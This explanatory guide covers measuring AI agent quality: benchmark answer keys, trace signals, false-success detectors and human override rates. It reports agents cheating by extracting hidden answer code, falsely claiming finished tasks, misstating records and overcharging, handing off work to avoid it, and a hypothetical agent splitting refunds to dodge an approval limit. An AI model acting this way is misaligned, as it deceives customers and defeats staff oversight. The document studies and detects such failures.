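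*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test built on this principle. A language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent has tools and a written policy. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the single correct final state. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and to know how much she would save in each of two ways. The agent passes only if that return is the only change to the database and the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

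Yao and colleagues could write an answer key because they had refined each simulated customer's instructions until only one outcome was possible. A live return has no answer key, so the retailer has to calculate the right outcome from its own records. Those records must not depend on the agent. If the agent itself entered the number of returned shirts, one mistake would corrupt both the refund and the figure used to check it. The warehouse scan, the price paid and the original card number all come from sources other than the agent.

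The retailer can then write its definition as three checks and run them the day after each case closes:

```
A refund is correct if
    the ledger has exactly one refund for this return
    AND the amount = the price paid for the scanned items
    AND the recipient = the card that paid for the order
    AND (the amount is $200 or less OR staff approved it first)
    AND no other order or account detail changed

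A refusal is correct if
    (the return was more than 30 days after delivery
        OR the warehouse scanned no item)
    AND the ledger has no refund for this return
    AND the agent sent a reply and recorded the true reason

A hand-off is correct if
    (the refund exceeds $200 OR the customer asked for a person
        OR a needed record is missing)
    AND the facts in the note match the order record
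    AND a staff member has opened the case
```

If a record needed for a check is missing, the result should be "unknown", because counting the case as a pass would let a broken data feed raise the success rate.

Some of these lines follow *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which recommends accepting every end state that a successful agent could produce and checking for changes that should not have happened. It also recommends a target that an agent can't reach trivially. In τ-bench, for example, some airline tasks are impossible by design, such as changing a nonrefundable ticket, and the agent passes by leaving the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Without the line requiring a reply and a true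 reason, a version of the retailer's agent that had stopped answering would pass every case with an invalid return.

### Right result, wrong procedure

An agent can reach the correct end state and still break the rules on the way. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass one of their tasks even if it issued a return without the customer confirmation that the policy requires.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often runs that pass τ-bench contain such violations. They ran three models four times on each task and had GPT-5 review the transcripts against six requirements. The agent had to follow the policy, describe it correctly, do what it claimed to have done, report data accurately, respect the customer's stated wishes and answer every direct question. The paper calls a run a corrupt success if it passed the benchmark but failed any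 of the six requirements.

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and whether the tasks were for the shop or the airline. In the shop tasks, success rates fell once the models had to meet all six requirements, from 79% to 58% for GPT-5, from 61% to 27% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, and from 68% to 16% for Mistral-Large-3. Mistral dropped from second place to last.

In one airline case, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her account, which listed her as a regular member, but still described her as a Gold member in its note when it transferred her to a staff member. It received full marks because it had looked up the account and left the database unchanged. A staff member who trusted the note could have given her compensation she was not owed. The retailer's hand-off check compares the note with the order record to catch this kind of error.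 In another case that passed, Mistral charged a customer $209 after she had agreed to $69.

The 27–78% range does not measure serious harm, because an unanswered question disqualifies a case just as an unauthorized payment does. It also depends on how GPT-5 judged the transcripts, including its own. Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% of them. They checked only violations that GPT-5 had reported, so they could not tell how many it had missed. The simulation also caused some of the violations by occasionally ending a conversation before the agent could act.

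One of those early endings exposed a fault in the answer key. GPT-5 had refused a customer's forbidden requests and offered her a new booking that the policy allowed. She accepted, but the simulation stopped before GPT-5 could make the booking. The key allowed no change to the database, so GPT-5 passed, but it would have failed if it had made the booking. The retailer would make the same mistake if its policy allowed store credit for an expired card but its refund check accepted only card payments.

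Anthropic advises against checking that an agent took particular steps in a particular order, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. Its sample test for a refund still requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, keep the refund to $100 or less and send a confirmation. This fits the advice if the retailer checks only the steps that its policy makes mandatory. For example, the retailer would check that the agent verified the customer before issuing the refund, but not whether it looked up the order first.

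The definition of success must also specify whose interests count. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in a later version of τ-bench by finding a loophole in the policy, and calls the result a better solution for the user. A company that loses money when customers use such loopholes might still prefer to count the result as a failure.

### Partial, refused and handed-over cases

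For tasks with several parts, Anthropic recommends partial credit. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund has done better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit helps engineers find where a version goes wrong, but it can weaken a release metric. Suppose three quarters of the retailer's wrong cases earn half credit. The new version's success rate rises from 96% to 97.5% and the old version's from 98% to 98.75%, so the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.25 even though customers received the same refunds. The retailer should keep partial scores for diagnosis and count a refund of the wrong amount as a failure in the release metric.

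A justified refusal counts as a success, even though the customer may dislike it. Satisfaction scores are a poor guide here because an agent that approved every request would probably get higher scores.

Hand-offs need a separate count. If the retailer leaves them out of the success rate, a version can improve its score by avoiding difficult cases. For example, a cautious version might hand over 500 of its 1,000 cases and get 10 of the other 500 wrong. Its error rate on the cases it finishes is 2%, the same as the old version's, but staff now handle half the cases. If the retailer instead counts every hand-off as a failure, the agent scores worse for handing a $900 refund request to staff, as the policy requires. The retailer can avoid both problems by reporting the shares of all cases that the agent completed correctly, got wrong and handed over, and by applying the hand-off check to the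 last group.

### Success on repeated attempts

An average success rate does not show whether an agent handles the same request consistently, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate several patches and keep one that works, but it doesn't suit a retailer whose agent issues refunds, because each attempt takes effect.

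Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^3 scores. If an agent has a 75% chance of success on every task, its pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%. If it always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass^3 is 75%.

Real agents fall between the two. On the shop tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. Its failures were therefore concentrated in the harder tasks.

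Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k for a task by dividing the number of ways to choose *k* successful runs by the number of ways to choose any *k* runs. If three of four runs succeed, three of the six possible pairs contain only successful runs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 50%.

The retailer can't measure pass^k during a canary because each live return happens only once, so it would have to replay the same requests several times on a copy of its order system. If pass^k is far below the average success rate, the agent treats identical requests differently. If the two are close, certain kinds of return fail almost every time, and the retailer can find those and route them to staff.

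The definition of success also affects pass^k. When Cao and colleagues applied their six requirements, GPT-5's pass^4 on the shop tasks fell from 58% to 24%, the best result of any model in either domain.

### How much the scoring rule can matter

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got very different results under three scoring rules. The 50% time horizon is the time people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

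The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
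|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model's behavior was the same in every row, and METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the disputed attempts is not a neutral compromise, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. This is why the middle interval is so wide.

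The retailer could face a similar choice. Suppose the new version learns that refunds above $200 need approval and starts paying a $300 refund as two payments of $150. The customer receives the right amount on the right card, but no staff member has approved it. If the agent did this in 50 of its 1,000 cases, in addition to the 40 it gets wrong, its error rate would be 9% with the split payments counted as failures, 4.2% with them discarded, and 4% with them counted as successes. The refund check above would fail them because it requires exactly one refund per return, though a check on the total alone would pass them. The retailer should settle the rule before the canary starts, because a team that wants to ship would have a reason to choose the most favorable rule after seeing the results.

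## Reading task quality from traces

The retailer's refund check runs the day after a case closes. It shows which refunds were wrong but not how the agent went wrong, and it can't detect a false statement in a reply. A trace records, in order, an agent's messages, tool calls, tool results and timings on one task. It is complete as soon as the agent stops, so a team can start looking for problems in traces within minutes of starting a canary.

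### What a trace records

Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, list four kinds of information at each step of an agent's run: its reasoning, the response or action it proposes, the action it takes, and what its tools return. They argue that many failures are visible only in this record. Suppose the new version of the retailer's agent stops looking up the warehouse scan and refunds whatever the customer claims to have returned. Most refunds are still correct because most customers are honest. The traces show the missing lookup from the first case, before a dishonest customer has exploited it.

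OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for the data programs report about their own operation. In its format, a trace consists of spans. Each span records one operation with its start and end times, and can contain other spans. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives standard names to an agent's operations, such as `invoke_agent` for a run of the agent, `chat` for a call to the model and `execute_tool` for a tool call. A simplified trace of one refund might look like this, where tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads and writes:

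```
invoke_agent refund-agent      agent version 2, 38 seconds
    chat                       1,850 tokens in, 40 out
    execute_tool get_order     result: 2 shirts at $40 each
    chat                       2,010 tokens in, 35 out
    execute_tool get_scan      result: 1 shirt returned
    chat                       2,090 tokens in, 45 out
    execute_tool pay_refund    amount: $80, result: paid
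    chat                       2,160 tokens in, 70 out, finish reason: stop
```

Every operation succeeded, so the error field is empty, and the finish reason shows that the model ended normally. But the refund is wrong, because the customer returned one $40 shirt and received $80. A program can find the mistake only by comparing the result of `get_scan` with the amount in `pay_refund`.

That comparison needs the contents of the tool calls, because without them the trace above would look the same as the trace of a correct refund. But a team may not have kept the contents. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the list of standard fields, warns that tool arguments and results may contain sensitive information, and the conventions make recording the messages optional for the same reason. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, shows that one line of code starts recording calls made through OpenAI's Python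 library, but the team has to turn on message text separately. For production systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends storing the content elsewhere, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the trace.

The fields for the agent's version and the conversation ID also matter for a canary. The version separates the canary from the control. Since one return can produce several conversations, the retailer should add the return number to every trace.

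The conventions are not yet stable. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, still labels them "Development" and had made no official release there by August 21. OpenTelemetry has already renamed some fields, such as `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens`, which is now `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`. If the retailer upgraded its recording library together with its agent, a chart that read the old field would show the new version using no input tokens. The canary and the control should therefore use the same recording library, and the retailer should upgrade it in a separate release.

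### Signals available at once

A program can compute the following signals as each case ends. None of them measures whether the refund was right, and each has at least one innocent explanation.

| Signal | Failure it may indicate | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Same tool call repeated | Agent ignores the result, or pays twice | The tool timed out and the agent tried again |
| Failed tool call | Agent invents the missing result | The agent noticed the error and recovered |
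| Loop: a series of calls recurs | Agent can't make progress | The return has five items, and each needs the same lookups |
| More steps or tokens per case | Agent is confused or has lost information | Harder cases, or more careful checking |
| Claim of completion with no write operation | False success | A staff member had already paid the refund |
| Early stop | Agent gave up or skipped a check | The case was simple, or the customer left |
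| Hand-off to a person | Agent avoids cases it should finish | The refund exceeds $200, or the customer asked for a person |

A write operation is a tool call that changes a record, such as `pay_refund`, whereas `get_order` only reads one. If the agent's reply tells a customer that it has sent the money, but the trace contains no successful `pay_refund`, the claim is probably false. The retailer will find the same mistake in the ledger the next day, but the trace shows it before the reply goes out, so the agent's software could hold the reply until someone checks it.

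A write operation can also be missing from a trace because of a recording fault. OpenTelemetry (2026) points out that an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. If half the new version's cases suddenly lack `pay_refund` while the ledger shows the usual number of payments, the retailer should repair the recording before it judges the agent. It should also keep every trace from the canary instead of a sample. A thousand cases a week is little data, and a discarded trace can't be matched with a complaint that arrives three weeks later.

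Failed tool calls are more informative when read with what the agent did next, because agents do not always invent the missing result. The retailer should count cases where a lookup failed and the agent paid a refund without retrying the lookup.

Hand-offs need a similar breakdown. A rise in the share of cases handed over is ambiguous, but the retailer can sort them by the valid reasons for a hand-off in its definition of success. If the new version hands over more cases that fit none of those reasons, it is passing on work it should do itself.

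### How often agents claim success falsely

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies false success, in which the agent says the task is done but the system of record shows that it is not. The main data were 9,876 runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, which adds telecom tasks to the original airline and retail tasks. In 1,730 runs, the final state of the database did not match the expected one.

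Advani sorted these failures by the agent's closing message. A program searched for phrases that claim completion, such as "has been processed", and for phrases that admit failure or hand the case over, such as "unable" or "transferred to a human". It labeled a run a false success if it found only the first kind, an honest failure if it found only the second, and ambiguous if it found both or neither. Advani then checked 200 of the labels by hand and agreed with 91.5% of them.

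False successes made up 45% of the failures in the airline tasks and 47–48% in the shop tasks, where they were about 10% of all runs. In the telecom tasks, they made up only 3% of failures. The telecom customers could check the result themselves, which may discourage false claims, but Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because the study had only one such domain, with 15 false successes. The share also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. Qwen's recorded reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

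The false-success label covers wrong actions as well as missing ones. An agent that refunded the wrong shirt and truthfully reported that the refund "has been processed" would count, because the database was wrong and the message claimed completion. A search for missing write operations would not find that run.

The second set of data came from AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. An agent can record "success" or "fail" in a database when it finishes, so Advani did not need to interpret its wording. Two of the four agent designs always recorded "success", and Advani excluded them, along with runs that recorded nothing. The agent had claimed success in 75.8% of the remaining 1,879 failed runs. This figure covers only two designs running older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, but it shows that false success isn't limited to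 customer service.

### Text classifiers and model graders

Advani then tested how well software could detect the false successes, and reported the results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If a detector gives every run a suspicion score, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and ranking runs backwards gives less than 0.5. AUROC does not depend on how common failures are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms.

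The simple detectors were text classifiers. They counted words and word pairs in each run, gave more weight to those that were rare in other runs, and learned from labeled examples which ones indicated a false success. On tau2-bench tasks outside the training data, the main classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better.

The alternative was a model grader, a language model that scores an agent's work against written criteria. Advani tried five models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) with five sets of instructions. The best result was 0.64, from Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. Giving graders the official requirements of each task did not help.

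Advani attributes this to graders treating confident language as evidence of success. On a 0-to-1 scale of how likely a run was to have failed, three of the graders scored runs with confident closing messages 0.27 to 0.36 lower than runs that admitted failure, regardless of the outcome. This can't be the whole explanation, because removing the closing message raised Sonnet's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64. Graders reading a transcript also can't see the final database, but neither could the classifiers, which did better.

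To show what this would mean for a team with limited time, Advani calculated what happens when people review only the most suspicious runs.

| Share of runs flagged | Classifier: false successes found | Classifier: flags that were right | Best grader: false successes found | Best grader: flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% | 58% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% | 55% |

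The classifier found far more false successes than the grader at every level, but the figures imply that Advani tested the two detectors on different mixes of runs. The share of false successes in a set equals the flag rate times the share of flags that were right, divided by the share of false successes found. When the classifier flagged 10% of runs, half of its flags were false alarms, so its set contained 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72, or 7%, false successes. This matches the full corpus with other failures excluded. The grader's set contained 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13, or 45%, which is close to the proportion in the smaller, balanced set that Advani built for testing graders. If 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect grader that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of them.

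If the grader's hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same on the 7% mix, it would find about 16% of the false successes, and only about one in nine of its flags would be right. So the classifier does outperform the grader, whose apparently better precision comes from the balanced set.

The classifier's 72% is probably optimistic too. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, finding 72% with so few false alarms corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.94, which the classifier reached when the same tasks appeared in both training and testing. On unseen tasks its AUROC was 0.83, which under the same assumption corresponds to finding about 46%. The retailer's returns resemble one another from week to week, so its result might fall between 46% and 72%.

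The AppWorld result looks stronger, at 0.95 for the classifier and at most 0.54 for the graders. However, every run in that set had failed, so the detectors were separating agents that falsely claimed success from agents that admitted failure. A team doesn't need a detector for this, because the agent has already recorded whether it claimed success. In production, the difficult task is to separate false claims of success from true ones, and the AppWorld figures don't measure that.

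The classifier also transfers poorly. When Advani trained it on the airline tasks and tested it on the shop tasks, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, depending on the method. Adding 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain raised it to 0.79–0.83. The classifier did better on model families missing from the training data, with an average AUROC of 0.91, though the tasks were the same. Transfer between 2024 models and newer ones gave an AUROC of 0.73.

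These results all come from simulated customers, and newer models might be better graders than the five Advani used. Advani recommends using the classifier only to choose runs for review, and checking the database directly where mistakes are expensive. The retailer can look up every claimed refund in its ledger, so it needs a classifier mainly for promises that leave no record it can query, such as "I have asked the warehouse to hold your parcel".

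### Detection without labeled failures

A team that has just launched an agent may have no labeled failures to train a classifier on. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested detectors that need only examples of successful runs. Each detector measures how much new runs differ from those examples and flags the runs that differ most. The test set contained 660 τ-bench runs, of which only 64 had succeeded.

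They compared these detectors with much cruder measures, because failing runs are often longer and a sophisticated detector may measure little more than length.

| Signal | AUROC, all runs | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of transcript | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Repeated cycles of calls | 0.67 | – | – |
| Text compared with successful runs | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
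| Model grader (Mistral 24B) | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Model's internal states compared with successful runs | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Counting steps identified failed runs better than the cycle detector, the text comparison or the grader did. The grader labeled 99% of runs as failures. But the relationship between run length and failure depended on the task. On airline tasks, the agent worked longer before giving up, while on shop tasks, failed runs were slightly shorter than successful ones. Flagging long runs would therefore have helped on airline tasks but done slightly worse than guessing on shop tasks.

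The text comparison was fragile for a different reason. Its AUROC was 0.81 when GPT-4o played the customer but only 0.55 when an open model did. The wording of the customers' messages had affected a score meant to describe the agent. A retailer could see the same effect when a holiday sale brings in different customers.

The best signal was the model's internal states, meaning the numbers the network computes just before each action. Its AUROC fell to 0.68 after Naagarajan and Streif removed the effect of length, and to 0.62 on a smaller set of runs without any tool errors. Most companies that rent a model from a provider can't read these states, so they would have to rely on signals such as the text comparison and tool errors, which reached an AUROC of 0.68 on a smaller set of 165 runs.

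These agents also failed differently from the retailer's. They failed about 90% of the time, mostly by stopping or handing the customer over when they could still have finished the task. The retailer is more worried about an agent that confidently finishes with the wrong amount. The closest match in the study is a set of math problems on which models gave confident wrong answers. On the largest of those tests, the internal states scored 0.73 and the text comparison scored 0.58.

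Omissions also make it hard to say where a run went wrong. Some monitoring tools point a reviewer to the step that caused a failure, and Naagarajan and Streif compared several such methods with a rule that always names the last step. On the three groups of runs with the most omissions, that rule was right 67–96% of the time and beat every method they tested, including GPT-4o. It did so because labelers have to assign an omission to some step, and by convention they choose the point where the agent gave up. When they replayed one model's failed runs, Naagarajan and Streif found that only 66 of 596 contained an action that made the goal unreachable. On failures of that kind alone, the last-step rule's accuracy fell to near chance. If a vendor claims that its tool finds the faulty step 80% of the time, the retailer should ask how often the last step would have been the right answer.

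False alarms are the main practical limit on the detector. When it is set to flag 10% of successful runs, only 25% of its flags are correct if 5% of runs fail, and only 6% are correct if 1% fail. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that such a detector should rank runs for human review rather than replace that review.

### Choosing cases to inspect

The same detector can still save the retailer time. Its published precision implies that it catches about 63% of failures. If it performed equally well on refunds, it would flag 25 of the canary's 40 wrong cases and 96 of the 960 correct ones. Reviewers would find 25 mistakes in those 121 cases, compared with about five in 121 cases chosen at random. Because the detector selects cases that look suspicious, the retailer would have to weight them before using them to estimate the agent's error rate or anything else.

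Flags are much less useful for comparing versions. On the same 1,000 cases, the old version would get 20 wrong. The detector would flag 13 of those and 98 of the 980 correct cases, or 111 in total. The new version makes twice as many errors but gets only ten more flags, for a total of 121. Chance alone would move either total by about ten in a typical week. A change in the new version's style that raised the share of correct cases flagged from 10% to 11% would also add about ten flags.

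### Comparing two versions

Traces are better at showing that a new version behaves differently. Suppose the old version averages eight steps per case, with a standard deviation of three, and the new one averages seven. After one day the canary has handled about 143 cases, so the standard error of its average is about 3/√143, or 0.25 steps. The drop of one step is four times that, so the retailer can be confident on the first day that the change is real. By then the canary would have made about six wrong refunds, against an expected three for the old version, which is only weak evidence that the new version is worse.

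The drop in steps does not show whether the new version is better or worse. If the retailer has combined `get_order` and `get_scan` into one tool, the agent needs one fewer call to get the same facts. The count also drops by one if the agent has stopped calling `get_scan`, but then it refunds customers for shirts they kept. The retailer can tell which change happened by counting how often each tool appears and reading a few traces from each version. It can then run the refund check on the cases without a scan lookup as soon as their records are available.

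A change can also add steps without affecting quality. A version that confirms the customer's address before every refund takes longer but may be just as accurate. The number of steps varies even when the agent is unchanged because, as Huo and colleagues point out, a language model can choose different tool calls for the same request. The retailer should therefore average over many cases and compare similar tasks, such as single-item returns in the canary with those in the control.

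Thresholds learned on the old version can therefore raise false alarms or miss mistakes in the new one. Suppose the retailer flags any case with more than 12 steps because few of the old version's correct cases were that long. A more careful new version would trigger many false alarms, and one that skipped the scan lookup would trigger fewer alarms while making more mistakes. Naagarajan and Streif similarly warn that their reference set of successful runs is no longer valid when the agent changes, as it usually does in a canary.

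The retailer can rebuild the reference from the new version's own cases once they have passed the refund check. This might not take long, because in Naagarajan and Streif's tests the detector stayed stable with as few as five successful runs, and the canary produces more than a hundred a day. But by then the retailer also has the refund check's results, and should compare the versions on those. The rebuilt detector remains useful for failures the refund check misses, such as telling a customer a false rule, if a person reads the cases it selects.

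## Corrections, edits and overrides by people

The retailer's staff already judge part of the agent's work when they approve or reject each refund above $200, finish the cases the agent hands over and repair mistakes that customers report. The override rate is the share of an agent's proposals or actions that people reject, change or reverse.

Overrides take little extra work to collect, because people make them as part of their normal jobs. The person making the override has the order and the policy on screen and has often done the same job for years. An override also tends to show what the agent should have done, as when a staff member changes a refund from $80 to $40. Staff may also notice errors that the refund check has no rule for, such as a reply that wrongly gives customers 60 days to return goods.

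The weakness is that people override only the errors they notice, and a new version can change how many they notice.

### What to count

| Signal | Numerator | Denominator | Time window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection before action | Proposed refunds that staff reject | Proposed refunds that staff decide on | Until the decision, up to 24 hours |
| Edit | Proposals that staff change and then approve | Proposals that staff approve | Until the decision, up to 24 hours |
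| Interruption | Cases in which a person stops the agent or takes over | Cases the agent starts | From the customer's first message to the agent's last |
| Later reversal | Refunds that a person cancels, reduces or tops up | Refunds the agent paid | 30 days from payment |
| Explicit rating | Thumbs-down ratings | Cases with a rating | 7 days from the end of the case |

The retailer should report these rates separately, because one can rise while another falls. If it also wants a single override rate, it should leave out the ratings and count each case once, even if a staff member edits a refund and a colleague later reverses it.

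Edits that change an amount, a recipient or a stated rule should be counted separately from edits to wording. If the new version writes more stiffly, staff may rewrite three times as many greetings even though refunds are just as accurate. Programmers' edits are just as ambiguous. Developers reportedly keep 52% of AI suggestions, a figure usually credited to Sabouri and colleagues' *Trust Dynamics in AI-Assisted Development* (2025), but the other 48% were not necessarily wrong. A developer may discard working code because it doesn't suit the project, and may keep code that contains a bug.

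By the end of a one-week canary, nobody has had time to reverse a refund paid on the last day, so the retailer should compare reversal rates for canary and control refunds of the same age.

Ratings depend on who chooses to give them. Suppose the old version underpays 10 customers in 1,000 and overpays 10, while the new one underpays 8 and overpays 32. If half of the underpaid customers give a thumbs-down and the overpaid ones never do, the old version gets five bad ratings for its errors and the new one gets four, even though the new one makes twice as many errors. Thumbs ratings also did not reveal GPT-4o's sycophancy. The retailer should publish the score together with the share of customers who rated their case, and use bad ratings mainly to find cases worth reading.

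### Why later reversals go unrecorded

Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, proposes labeling every agent task by its outcome: the agent finished without review, a person accepted the work, a person overrode it, the agent escalated the task by design, or someone abandoned it. Overrides are hard to label because a program has to match a later human action to an earlier agent output, and production systems often don't record the link. This is one of two reasons Young specifies the labels but does not implement them.

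Suppose the agent refunds $40 for a return worth $60. The customer phones, and a staff member adds the missing $20 through a separate payment tool, filing it as goodwill. The ledger records that payment with a customer number but no return number, so it won't turn up in a query for canceled refunds or for second payments on the same return. Matching by customer and date would find it, but would also count goodwill payments for late parcels.

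The retailer can solve this by having the payment tool save one more field:

```
agent action:   id 5512, return 8841, version 2, refund $40, Monday 10:02
human action:   id 9077, return 8841, corrects 5512, add $20, Thursday 15:40
```

When a staff member opens a manual payment, the tool can list the agent's recent actions on that account so the staff member can mark which one, if any, the payment corrects. This also links the error to the version that made it, even if the control handled the customer's second conversation.

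The absence of an override is ambiguous too, because it can mean either that somebody checked the work and agreed with it or that nobody looked. Young points out that when tasks are completed without review in a system built for human review, people may be bypassing the review. The retailer should therefore log whether a staff member opened the order record before approving.

There is no published norm for override rates, and Young found no population statistic for agents. The nearest figure comes from hospital software, where clinicians override about 90% of alerts (between 49% and 96%, depending on the study), but they are dismissing pop-up warnings, not reversing delegated work. The retailer therefore has to compare the override rate in its canary with the rate in its own control.

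### The formula behind the override rate

Let *e* be the share of the agent's proposals that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong proposals that people catch, and *f* the share of correct proposals that they override anyway. Wrong proposals that people override make up *e·d* of the total, and correct ones that they override make up (1 − *e*)·*f*. The override rate *o* is the sum:

o = e·d + (1 − e)·f

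Suppose staff must approve every refund in the canary and in a sample of 1,000 control cases. They override 1% of correct refunds because they sometimes misread the policy. They catch 60% of the old version's errors. The new version attaches a fluent summary to each proposal, and staff who rely on the summary catch only 20% of its errors.

| Per 1,000 proposals | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
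| Wrong | 20 | 40 |
| Wrong, and staff override | 12 | 8 |
| Correct, and staff override | 9.8 | 9.6 |
| Override rate | 2.18% | 1.76% |
| Wrong, and staff approve | 8 | 32 |

The override rate falls by about a fifth while the error rate doubles. The number of wrong refunds that reach customers quadruples, because the new version makes more mistakes and staff stop fewer of them. On these figures, the new version has the lower override rate whenever staff catch less than about 30% of its errors.

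Splitting *d* into two steps shows where the checking failed. Staff have to open the order record and then notice the mistake. If they opened 75% of the records for the old version and noticed 80% of the errors in them, they would catch 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% of all errors. If they opened only 25% for the new version and still noticed 80% of the errors in them, they would catch 20%. The retailer could easily see the drop in records opened on the first day of the canary, without knowing which refunds were wrong.

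The counts are also too small to rank the two versions reliably. The versions would produce about 22 and 18 overrides in 1,000 cases, and chance typically moves that difference by about six. Even if staff caught 60% of the errors in both versions, the expected counts would be 22 and 34, a gap of only about 1.6 standard errors. More weeks of data would fix this only if staff checked both versions equally well. Otherwise, the extra data would make the retailer more confident in the wrong ranking.

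A high override rate is more informative than a low one. Staff can override at most 100% of the wrong decisions, so the error rate is at least (*o* − *f*)/(1 − *f*), where *o* is the override rate and *f* is the share of correct decisions that staff override. If staff overrode 6% of refunds, and 1% of correct ones, at least 5% of the refunds would be wrong, however many errors staff missed. With the same *f*, an override rate of 1.76% implies only that at least 0.8% are wrong, which is true of both versions. A low override rate is therefore a poor reason to promote a version. A jump in overrides is a good reason to pause the rollout and read the overridden cases to check whether staff merely dislike a new screen layout.

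### Evidence that people check less

The assumed fall in *d* is large, but research on human supervision makes some fall plausible. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) found that both experts and novices monitor automation less closely when other tasks compete for their attention. Staff with a long approval queue face the same competition for their attention.

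People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a target, much as baggage screeners do. The volunteers missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when one image in a hundred did. These percentages don't carry over to approving refunds, which isn't a visual search. But if the effect does carry over, reviewers will get worse at catching an agent's remaining errors as the agent improves.

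Some direct evidence on *d* comes from medicine. Young cites controlled studies in which clinicians followed 27% to 42% of incorrect recommendations, depending on their expertise. They resisted the other 58% to 73%, which is close to the 60% assumed for the old version. Participants in an experiment may check more carefully than staff do in routine work.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission requests, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93% figure doesn't prove inattention, because most requests may be harmless. The share of dangerous requests that people stop is a better test. *Approval is not oversight*, a blog post by the company Unless, cites a different Anthropic announcement as reporting that users approved 97% of requests and that human review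 caught 13.6% of dangerous commands.

This account is second-hand, but it illustrates the formula well. If one request in a hundred were dangerous, people would reject three requests per hundred, of which on average 0.136 would be dangerous. More than 95% of rejections would be of harmless commands, so a team could learn almost nothing about danger from the rejection rate.

People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study of Claude Code, in which new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps rather than about 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving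 each step, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

If that reading is right, a rise in interruptions can mean that people trust the agent more. Part of the pattern may also arise because people who distrusted the agent probably didn't reach 750 sessions. An uneven mix of reviewers can distort a canary's results. If the retailer's most experienced staff supervise the new version, its approvals and interruptions will differ from the control's even if the two versions are identical. Assigning staff to versions at random removes that difference.

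In the same study, Anthropic also found that the agent's uninterrupted working time in the longest-running sessions rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. A team that compared interruptions per session before and after a release would be comparing sessions of different lengths.

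### Merged and reverted code

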